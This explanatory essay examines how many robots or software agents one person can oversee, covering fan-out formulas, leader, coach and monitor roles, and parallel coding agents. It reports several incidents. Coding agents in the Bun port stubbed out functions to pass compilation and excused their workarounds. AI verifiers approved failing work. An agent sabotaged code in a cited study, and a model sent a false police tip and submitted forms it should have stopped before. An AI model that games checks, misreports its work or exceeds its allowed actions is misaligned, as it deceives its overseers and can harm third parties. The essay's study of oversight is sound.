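The two views differ more over machines that question or refuse instructions. Lyons and colleagues count this among the signs of agency, and cite a survey in which most people thought autonomous military robots should be able to refuse orders that break the rules of engagement. But a machine can refuse an instruction without being a teammate, as a microwave oven does when it won't start with its door open. A teammate would also have to explain its refusal and take account of the operator's reply, and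 this exchange would take some of the operator's time.

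## What do leaders, coaches and monitors do, and can their work be measured?

The word "operator" poorly describes a person who gives a robot an order, hears its objection and answers it. Researchers who use team models borrow terms from human teams to describe this work. A leader sets goals and divides the work, a coach improves how the members perform, and a monitor watches the work and steps in when something goes wrong. One person may do all three jobs within an hour, but each takes up her time in a different way.

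### Where the roles come from

The leader, coach and monitor roles come from separate research on dividing tasks, on robots that learn and on supervision, rather than from a single theory meant to replace span of control.

Human-robot interaction has an older list of roles. *Problem Domains in HRI*, a chapter of the online survey that includes *Teams*, credits five of them to Scholtz: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. The chapter adds the mentor (a robot that teaches or leads a person) and the information consumer (a person who uses a robot's reports but doesn't control the robot). In *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, Scholtz (2003) described the information that people and robots need at different levels of interaction and proposed an evaluation method based on situation awareness.

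The old list matches the new one only loosely. Scholtz's supervisor covers both the leader and the monitor, but the list has no coach. The mechanic comes closest, since he also changes the robot, while in the mentor role the robot teaches the person. The coach is probably missing because most robots then learned little from the people who ran them.

Research on human teams covers leading, coaching and monitoring. Richard Hackman and Ruth Wageman treat coaching as part of a leader's job, aimed at a team's effort, its strategy and its members' skills. Eduardo Salas and colleagues count mutual monitoring, in which members watch one another's work while doing their own, as a core part of teamwork. Robots do little monitoring in return, so the operator does work that the members of a human team would share.

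The three roles also leave out the work of passing the robots' information on to other people, which kept the commanders of the hundred-robot swarm busy. IJtsma and Hargis (2025) cite reviews which found that people working with robots have to do this, as well as monitor and redirect the robots and diagnose failures.

### Leaders and the division of work

Deciding who does what can get harder much faster than the team grows. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a participant, a human assistant and a robot had to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts. All three could fetch a kit but only the two people could build one, so there were six ways to assign each kit and 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways to assign all eight. A second robot that could only fetch would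 raise that to 8⁸, or nearly 17 million.

Many of those divisions would have worked badly, because only two workers could fetch at once and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. Each of the 24 participants tried three ways of dividing the work, and in all three the robot's scheduling program set the order of the tasks.

| Who divided the work | Planning | Assembly | Total |
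|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| The participant chose her own tasks and the robot divided the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Letting the robot decide saved 347 seconds, of which 285 came from faster planning and 62 from a better plan. Participants did each kind of planning only once, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

Most participants preferred to let the robot decide, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer partial control. One who disagreed wrote that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Participants who had a say gave themselves 11 or 12 percent more work than the robot gave them.

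In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to work out the schedule, which really came from the same program. Participants felt that the person liked and understood them better than the robot had. But authority over the schedule raised the robot's standing more than the person's.

The neglect-time formula can describe this kind of leadership if it counts teams instead of robots. A plan that took 315 seconds to make kept the team busy for 582 seconds, so a person who did nothing but plan could serve 582/315 + 1, or about 2.8 such teams. Nobody has tested this figure, and it assumes that every plan works through to the end. By this formula, a leader's span depends on how long plans take to make and how long they last, and the number of machines matters only if it changes one of these times.

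Leaders can also save time by giving each member a standing role instead of handing out tasks one by one. In one experiment, 24 people each ran several unmanned vehicles with a teammate to defend a simulated military base. Some had a human teammate and the rest had a software agent. The teams divided tasks either at the operator's direction or by each member's role. Teams with roles did better on every performance measure, and their operators reported less workload.

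In one experiment, teams with a software teammate performed as well as teams of two people, although people communicated more with human teammates and rated them as more trustworthy and reliable. Each team had only two members, so the experiment doesn't show how many members one leader could serve. Fixed roles may work less well when one member is overloaded and another has nothing to do.

### Coaches and lessons that lengthen neglect time

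A coach spends more time on a robot now so that it will need less later. The robot in the running example works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. If the operator adds 15 seconds of teaching to each visit, interaction time rises to 45 seconds and fan-out drops from four to three. Suppose that each round of teaching lengthens the neglect time by 10 percent:

| Rounds completed | Neglect time | Fan-out while she teaches | Fan-out if she stops |
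|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 s | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 132 s | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 145 s | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 233 s | 6.2 | 8.8 |

The operator needs five rounds before she can teach and still run the four robots she started with. After ten rounds she can stop teaching and run eight. The 10 percent rate of improvement is invented, and no robot would keep improving that fast. But a designer who compared fan-outs on the first day would have advised her not to teach, and a neglect time measured before the lessons would be badly out of date after them. The operator also has to notice the improvement and leave the robot alone for longer.

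Operators recover the time they spend teaching much sooner if robots share what they learn. Ten lessons of 15 seconds take two and a half minutes, which would be enough for a whole fleet if every lesson improved every robot. Teaching a hundred robots separately would take more than four hours.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied fleets of this kind, in which every robot runs the same control program. When a robot gets into difficulty, a person temporarily takes over its controls. The system records each situation and the person's actions, adds these examples to the earlier ones and retrains the shared program. Robots that learn only from demonstrations recorded in advance tend to make small mistakes that lead them into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where they make bigger mistakes. Corrections give them examples from those situations.

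When there are few people and many robots, a person or program has to choose which robot gets help. Hoque and colleagues' method sends help first to stuck robots, then to those whose program has low confidence in its next action, then to those likely to get stuck soon. For an initial period, though, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because freeing a robot adds no example of how to do the task, and people are more useful steering the robots that are still moving.

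The researchers compared methods by their return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

Here N is the number of robots, M the number of supervisors, R the fleet's total reward (in the experiments, the number of tasks it completed) and H the total time that supervisors spent helping. The formula divides the average reward per robot by the average helping time per supervisor, with the 1 included only to prevent division by zero. A coach wants the result to keep rising, because that means the fleet is getting more done for each hour of help.

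ROHE can't show how many coaches to employ. If twenty coaches give the same total help as ten and the fleet does equally well, the score doubles, because each coach worked half as long. ROHE is a fair way to compare methods only when the fleet and the staff stay the same.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the new method completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three settings: walking humanoids, four-legged robots and robot hands turning a cube. Its ROHE was up to 8.8 times as high. However, the supervisors were trained programs rather than people. Hoque and colleagues also assumed that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. This leaves out context switching, which Olsen and Goodrich suspected was the main limit on fan-out.

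The method had only a small advantage in a physical test with four robot arms and two people. The arms pushed a block towards a target, and often several pushes were equally good. People chose among them arbitrarily, so the program could appear uncertain when it didn't need help.

When robots share a program, the coach's workload depends more on how often the fleet meets something new than on how many robots it has. Adding fifty identical robots to the same warehouse should require few new lessons, but adding fifty of a different model may require many. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, points out that learned programs are often tied to a particular body, so engineers have to match up joints and sensors before one model can use what another has learned.

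By then, sharing lessons had become an expected part of running a fleet. In Nguyen and colleagues' example of a factory, the robots receive a skill update every night. They also warn that unsafe knowledge can spread in the same way. A coach who teaches one robot a bad habit may have several hundred robots to correct by morning if they share a program.

### Monitors and rare failures

Each extra machine gives a monitor more to watch, and people watch badly when little happens. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

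A simple calculation shows what it does to span of control. Suppose that an operator looks at each robot in turn for ten seconds, and that a silent failure should last no more than a minute on average before she notices. If she always spots a failure when she looks, the average delay is half the time it takes to go round the fleet. A round can then last two minutes, enough for 12 robots. If she spots a failure with probability p at each look, the average delay for a round of length T is

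delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Chance of spotting a failure at each look | Longest round | Robots she can watch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 s | 12 |
| 80% | 80 s | 8 |
| 50% | 40 s | 4 |

An operator who starts a shift with 12 robots may therefore have too many by the end, even though the robots haven't changed. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each look is an independent chance to notice a problem. Someone who has overlooked a frozen camera once may well overlook it again for the same reason.

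After noticing a problem, the monitor also has to take over in time. The drivers described earlier were slow to take over even with only one vehicle to watch. McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, found that five of six operators violated airspace when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Six people are too few to give a reliable rate.

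Operators can also make things worse by intervening. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, 2022) compared robots with a human operator to robots working alone in 16 search-and-rescue missions. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or to get through difficult terrain, but some of their other interventions were unnecessary or harmful. All the operators were experts, so the results may not apply to beginners. Robinson also cites research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

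A monitor's work therefore needs at least two measures: how long failures last before she acts, and how often her action improves on what the robot would have done. Measuring the second requires runs without an operator, like Robinson's.

### A machine between the operator and the robots

If leading takes too much of an operator's time, she can hand some of it to a machine. *Teams* distinguishes strategic, tactical and operational commands, and an operator who gives only the strategic ones has fewer to give. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida built a software agent called RoboLeader to handle the rest. The operator deals with RoboLeader instead of each robot, and RoboLeader plans routes for a group of ground robots and changes them when, for example, a street turns out to be hostile.

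*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) describes the first experiment, in which 30 people looked for targets with four or eight simulated robots. RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13 percent but did not help people find more targets. With eight robots, people found fewer targets than with four and reported a higher workload. *Roboleader*, which reports the same comparison, adds that situation awareness was significantly worse with eight robots.

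On an organisation chart, an operator with RoboLeader has one subordinate. RoboLeader took over much of the leading, but the operator still had to monitor the robots by searching the video from all of them, so the number of robots still mattered.

A second experiment, in Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011), in *RoboLeader*, gave 28 people four robots with which to corner a slowly moving truck while they looked for armed insurgents on video. When they planned the routes themselves, 63 percent trapped the truck. When RoboLeader helped, an average of 89 percent did:

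| Who planned | Participants who trapped the truck |
|---|---|
| The participant | 63% |
| The participant chose destinations and RoboLeader planned the routes | 96% |
| The same, with a display showing how well the robots were closing in | 86% |
| RoboLeader proposed destinations and routes | 86% |

People also reported less workload with RoboLeader. But they found between 61 and 64 percent of the insurgents with or without it, and their situation awareness didn't change. The truck moved at about three miles an hour, which made it fairly easy to catch.

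Spending less time on leading can improve monitoring in other settings. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments*, people managed routes for two robotic vehicles and the vehicle they were riding in. They detected more targets when RoboLeader took over some or all of the planning.

The operator also has to monitor RoboLeader, because it can be wrong. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* describes an experiment in which RoboLeader's advice was either 60 or 90 percent reliable, and tended either to raise false alarms or to miss dangers. According to Chen, Barnes and Qu, misses harmed the search for a safe route more than false alarms did. An operator can check a false alarm, but nothing prompts her to look for a danger that RoboLeader has missed.

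In a related experiment, people guided a convoy of three vehicles and had to reject RoboLeader's advice when it was wrong. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* reports that the advice was right 66 percent of the time. The researchers varied how much of its reasoning RoboLeader explained. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded that people who saw no reasoning were probably accepting advice without enough scrutiny, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed by it.

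### Managers made of software

RoboLeader planned routes, but a manager built on a language model can try to run a whole project. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) tested managers based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 20 simulated projects, such as launching a product, negotiating a contract or getting a university accredited. The manager could split tasks, assign them to AI or simulated human workers, inspect the results and send messages.

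The researchers compared three styles of management. One manager reasoned about the state of the project before each step, and another assigned every task at the start and left the workers alone. The third, a baseline, chose its types of action at random. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Style | Goals achieved | Rules and limits respected |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |
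| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The manager that intervened least achieved the most. The step-by-step manager got workers to finish about 80 percent of its tasks but reached less than a third of the goals, so a count of completed tasks would have greatly overstated its performance. Its projects were also slow, averaging 46.9 hours, because simulated people delayed the tasks that depended on their work. Its closer attention helped mainly with paperwork, where following the rules mattered more.

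The test probably exaggerates the case for leaving workers alone. Masters and colleagues stopped each project after 100 management actions, a limit that a manager who acts at every step is more likely to reach. Since the human workers were simulated, the results also don't show how people would respond to a software manager. Gombolay and colleagues' participants were happy to let a robot assign their work, but the trials lasted only about 15 minutes.

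These scores are a poor guide to what software managers can do now, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and much more capable models have followed. In the test, GPT-5 already planned far more than the older GPT-4.1. It split tasks 14 times as often and linked dependent tasks 26 times as often, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for updates.

Masters and colleagues would have a person set the goals and oversee the manager, which handles everything from moment to moment. They warn that a worker could be blamed for a failure the manager caused, and suggest that records of the manager's actions could help settle who was responsible. Somebody would have to read those records, which is also a form of monitoring.

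### Can a role model turn out to be wrong?

The fan-out formula estimates how many robots one person can operate, and experiments have shown its estimates to be both too high and too low. A list of roles can't be proved wrong in this way, because calling someone a coach doesn't predict how many robots she can teach or how much they will improve.

Some predictions that researchers have drawn from ideas about roles have failed. Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues did not prefer partial control, and they were not significantly more satisfied when they spent less time idle (the correlation was only 0.125). These predictions concern what people like, not how many machines they can direct.

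*Plan or not* (2014) tested the prediction that a robot needing constant guidance would take up a steady share of its supervisor's time, while one that could plan for itself would take up less and less as its partner learned that it could cope. The researchers counted how often people let ten seconds pass without responding, after which the robot went ahead with its own plan. This number changed significantly from one two-minute period to the next. But people interacted more as time ran out, possibly to improve their results, so the robot's role alone wasn't enough to predict their behaviour.

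If someone measures how long each role takes, we can estimate how many robots one operator can run. Suppose an operator spends six minutes of every hour planning, however many robots she has. Each robot also needs ten seconds of monitoring every two minutes, or five minutes an hour, plus one minute of coaching an hour. That leaves 54 minutes for robots that need six minutes each, so she can run nine.

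An experiment could test this time budget. Halving the planning time would leave her with 57 minutes, still enough for only nine robots, while halving the monitoring time would let her run 15. If better planning software helped as much as better alarms, the budget would be wrong. The first RoboLeader experiment is at least consistent with the budget, because software that took over planning didn't help people find more targets.

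The budget would probably fail in some of the same ways as fan-out. It allots the same time to planning, monitoring and coaching whether she has two robots or nine, but Crandall and Cummings found that people treat their robots differently as a team grows. It also counts a minute of coaching the same whether or not the lesson is useful. To find out if a lesson was useful, researchers would have to measure how much longer the robots could run alone afterward.

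## Does the framework carry over to software agents?

Many programmers now run several AI agents at once. These agents are programs built on language models that work towards a goal, such as fixing a bug, by reading files, writing code and running tests. The programmer faces much the same problem as a robot operator, since each agent can work alone for a while and then needs attention.

### From robots to runs

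Most of the robot terms have a counterpart in programming. The durations in this table are invented:

| Term | Meaning for a coding agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | How long the agent works before it finishes, gets stuck or asks something | 20 min |
| Interaction time | Briefing the agent, answering its questions and reviewing its work | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 min |
| Wait time | How long a finished or stuck agent sits idle before the developer returns | Depends on the other agents |

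The basic formula gives 20/10 + 1, or three agents. Since an agent does nothing while the developer briefs it or reviews its work, only two of the three are working at any moment.

Fan-out can fall because agents have improved. The time a developer needs to review a job depends on how much the agent produced, not on how long it ran. If a faster model does the same job in 5 minutes, fan-out drops from 3 to 1.5, but each job still takes 10 minutes of the developer's time. She therefore finishes six jobs an hour with two fast agents, as she did with three slow ones.

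Reviewing an agent's code can also take longer than the agent took to write it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a minute of an agent's writing takes 3.5 to 10 minutes to read. If an agent wrote without pause and the developer read every line, fan-out would be below 1.3. Agents also spend time searching and testing, so real fan-out is higher, but developers who run several agents have a strong reason to skim.

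Waiting does less harm with software agents than with robots. A neglected drone may crash, but a coding agent that has finished leaves its result on the disk for the developer to look at later. She can start more agents than fan-out allows if she doesn't mind a backlog. However, one developer told Long and colleagues that by the time they got back to a window, they couldn't remember what they had asked for in it. The greater danger comes from agents that are still running and can delete files or send messages.

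### Three agents at a time

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at once, and most ran between two and four. The most each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, although one person also gave small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't change each other's output. One had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have. The signals people missed most often were errors and requests for clarification, so agents waited for answers, much like the unnoticed aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

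The researchers then built a tool that suggests which jobs can run side by side, records each agent's work and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work, spent up to 20 minutes on one project with the tool and up to 20 minutes on another without it. Each project had six tickets, small jobs with written requirements.

| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
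|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People completed 63 percent more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. One participant said they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply, and another said they ended up "not thinking as hard".

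The experiment also left out a large part of interaction time, because participants didn't have to review code or merge it into the project. It shows that a dashboard helps people keep more agents busy, but not whether they could still run three if they had to vouch for the code.

### Waits of unknown length

Neglect time is useful only if the operator can do something else with it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent work. This sometimes helped, as when one caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, but it mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, which often held their attention longer than they had intended. Seven picked up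 their phones or looked at social media.

The fan-out formula treats 20 minutes of neglect as 20 minutes the developer can give to other agents. If she can't tell whether she has 20 minutes or one, she'll probably spend some of that time checking on the first agent.

To give people something related to do during the run, Pu and colleagues put a second chat beside the agent's that listed decisions the agent had made without asking and suggested ideas to explore. In a test, the 16 participants switched away less and felt more involved. They also noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. But their mental workload went up, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the main job. The extra interaction seems to have been useful, as the team view would predict, but it still used attention that could have gone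 to another agent.

### Is four the limit?

Several programmers have described a personal ceiling of about four agents. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts his own at three or four. He finds that much of the strain comes from knowing that a thread he hasn't looked at for twenty minutes may be going wrong. He also reports that the programmer Simon Willison said running four agents in parallel leaves you worn out by 11 in the morning.

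Other reports give higher numbers for easier work. Willison said his most extreme case was probably six agents running the same instructions on six similar projects. He also quotes Peter Steinberger, another heavy user, who runs three to eight. Osmani thinks that the difficulty of each job matters more than the number of jobs, and that two agents on new design problems can be more tiring than four on routine conversions.

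These are impressions from enthusiasts, and nobody measured the quality of the code, but they agree with the interviews at Microsoft. Osmani stops at three or four agents because six produce more code than three but less that he is willing to merge without checking it again.

### Approving almost at once

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) required people to approve work before handing it in. The tasks, mostly in programming and data analysis, involve three roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor changes the files and a verifier gives the final verdict. Eighteen people completed 40 sessions, either alone, in teams of three, or as the verifier with two AI agents in the other roles.

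| | Alone | With two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median length | 11 min | 3 min | 26 min |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions in which people approved the work | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Sessions whose work passed every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |

People working with agents typically took two actions in three minutes, and at least 12 of their 16 approvals were for work that failed some check. The count of failed approvals slightly overstates the problem because the researchers regraded the work in an environment that couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests.

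Quick approval had some justification, because these participants passed about as many checks as people who worked alone, in roughly a quarter of the time. People can also be too generous without an AI partner. The teams of three people approved everything they produced, although none of it passed every check. The study was a small pilot in which the tasks differed between arrangements, so comparisons between the columns are rough.

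The result still shows a serious weakness in fan-out as a measure for software agents. In the example of the 20-minute run, a developer who skips the six-minute review cuts her interaction time from 10 minutes to 4, and her fan-out rises from three to six. Her span of control doubles by this measure because she has stopped checking the agents' work.

The remedy is to set a standard for the review, just as the original framework sets a minimum for the robot's performance. Suppose someone plants errors in the agents' work, and the developer catches 90 percent of them in a six-minute review and 30 percent in a one-minute review. Her fan-out is three if the standard is 90 percent and five if it is 30 percent, and either number is meaningful as long as it is reported with its standard.

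### A million lines that one person could not have read

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is hard to reconcile with a limit of four agents. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He had up to 64 agents working at once, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

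Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model the company had not yet released. But outsiders can confirm that the result works. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the new version was already in everyday use. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts such rewrites at about 18 months, with luck.

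The port added more than a million lines. At 30 lines a minute, reading them once would take about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks. Sumner therefore had to get the code checked in other ways:

- **Preparation:** He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, had agents write the rules down and check them, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.
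- **AI reviewers:** Two agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, with none of the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
- **Tests:** Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions (checks that the program does what it should). The tests were in a third language, so they worked on the new version without translation.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the process and read samples of its output. When he found a mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code. For example, some agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem disappeared within hours.

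Saying that Sumner had 64 subordinates would be misleading, for the same reason as with the swarm commander. He directed about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, and each workflow assigned jobs to its own agents. He supervised groups of agents, while Osmani supervises individual agents and has to judge their work himself.

The 11 days also leave out earlier work that the port depended on. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and people had spent years writing the tests. Olsen and Goodrich would have counted some of that work as interaction. A team building a new product has no old program or existing tests to rely on, so it would have to do much more of the judging itself.

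Sumner's AI reviewers might not have been enough without the compiler and the million assertions that also checked the work. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, when verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49 percent of the time, though they were small models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Failures that look like success

Tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, so a software agent can fail silently, just as a robot can.

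When software agents fail, the fault often enters the run long before it becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced faults in 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. The fault typically entered 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was 67 percent of the run. In a 20-minute run, such a fault would enter before the four-minute mark and stay hidden for about 13 minutes. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the tracing, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

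People miss failures in finished work too. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their program. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

A more public failure began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, which doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, according to press reports summarised in Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).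 The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission.

Anthropic's report of 9 October also described a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Filling in a form is a plausible example task, so the run may well have looked like a success. If the only measure is whether the agent completed something, its effectiveness never dropped and its neglect time never ended. In response, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limits the damage an agent can do while unmonitored, which is probably more reliable than asking people to monitor it more closely.

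The incident happened during automated testing, so it doesn't show how often a developer at her desk would miss something like it. But it weakens the idea that a software agent's work can always wait for a later check, because a developer can't take back a tip to the police the way she can discard bad code.

### Failures that spread

Averages and queue formulas work best when agents fail independently. But Sumner's agents interfered with one another within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files. They shared a folder, and one agent set aside the uncommitted changes in it. Another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards uncommitted changes altogether. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project.

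Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next. Kim and colleagues examined 384 cases in which AI verifiers approved failing work. In one recurring pattern, the verifier repeated the executor's claim of completion without checking it against the requirements, so its report of success added no evidence.

Agents given the same instructions may also go wrong in the same way. The agents that replaced Sumner's difficult functions with empty ones were following an instruction to get the code to compile. A developer who finds one such shortcut should therefore check the other agents' work for it.

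One advantage of shared failures is that a single correction may fix them all. Sumner's rule about workarounds, for example, reached every reviewer at once.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies currently build and deploy agents undermines human oversight. Their argument goes roughly like this:

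1. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces more material than she can follow.
2. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which she stops paying close attention to what she approves.
3. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill and the grasp of the situation that she needs to catch mistakes.
4. If developers train agents on her approvals, the agents may become better at producing work that is easy to approve.

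The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. The results of Kim and colleagues' three-minute sessions fit them, though the sessions were too short to show fatigue. The evidence for the third step comes largely from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts. Some participants in the ParallelPilot experiment said they kept a less detailed mental picture of the work, but 20 minutes is too short to show whether a skill fades. The fourth step, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential loop, is a plausible warning about what training could do.

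They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they reply, returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. They reject the claim that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.

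Some of their other remedies would make review measurable. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or employers could plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Agents could also present related changes together instead of asking permission at every step.

The Bun port is the best counterexample to the broad form of the argument. No person read most of the code, but the result was good enough for everyday use because something else did the detailed checking. Where no such check exists, as with the police tip, a person who approves without reading only appears to be checking.

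### Leader, coach or monitor?

People who run software agents do some of all three jobs. They lead when they divide a project and write briefs, and they monitor when they watch for stuck agents. In the ParallelPilot experiment, monitoring took about three quarters of each session and planning about one quarter. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly expects overseeing agents to involve allocating attention more than giving commands.

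Developers coach their agents mostly by writing. Nine of the 14 developers at Microsoft had written reusable instructions for their agents, and Sumner spent much of his time improving his.

Some programmers reject the managerial picture. Geoffrey Litt, whom Willison quotes, compares himself to a surgeon, who does the essential work while a team handles preparation and secondary tasks. His agents write documentation or attempt a rough version of a big change while he eats lunch or sleeps. Because he may discard the result, he can leave the agents alone for hours with little risk.

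None of the three roles quite covers judging finished work. A monitor watches for trouble during the run, and a coach tries to improve the next one, but somebody also has to decide whether to accept what the agent made. In the example of the 20-minute run, that decision takes six of the developer's ten minutes and is the part she can most easily skip.
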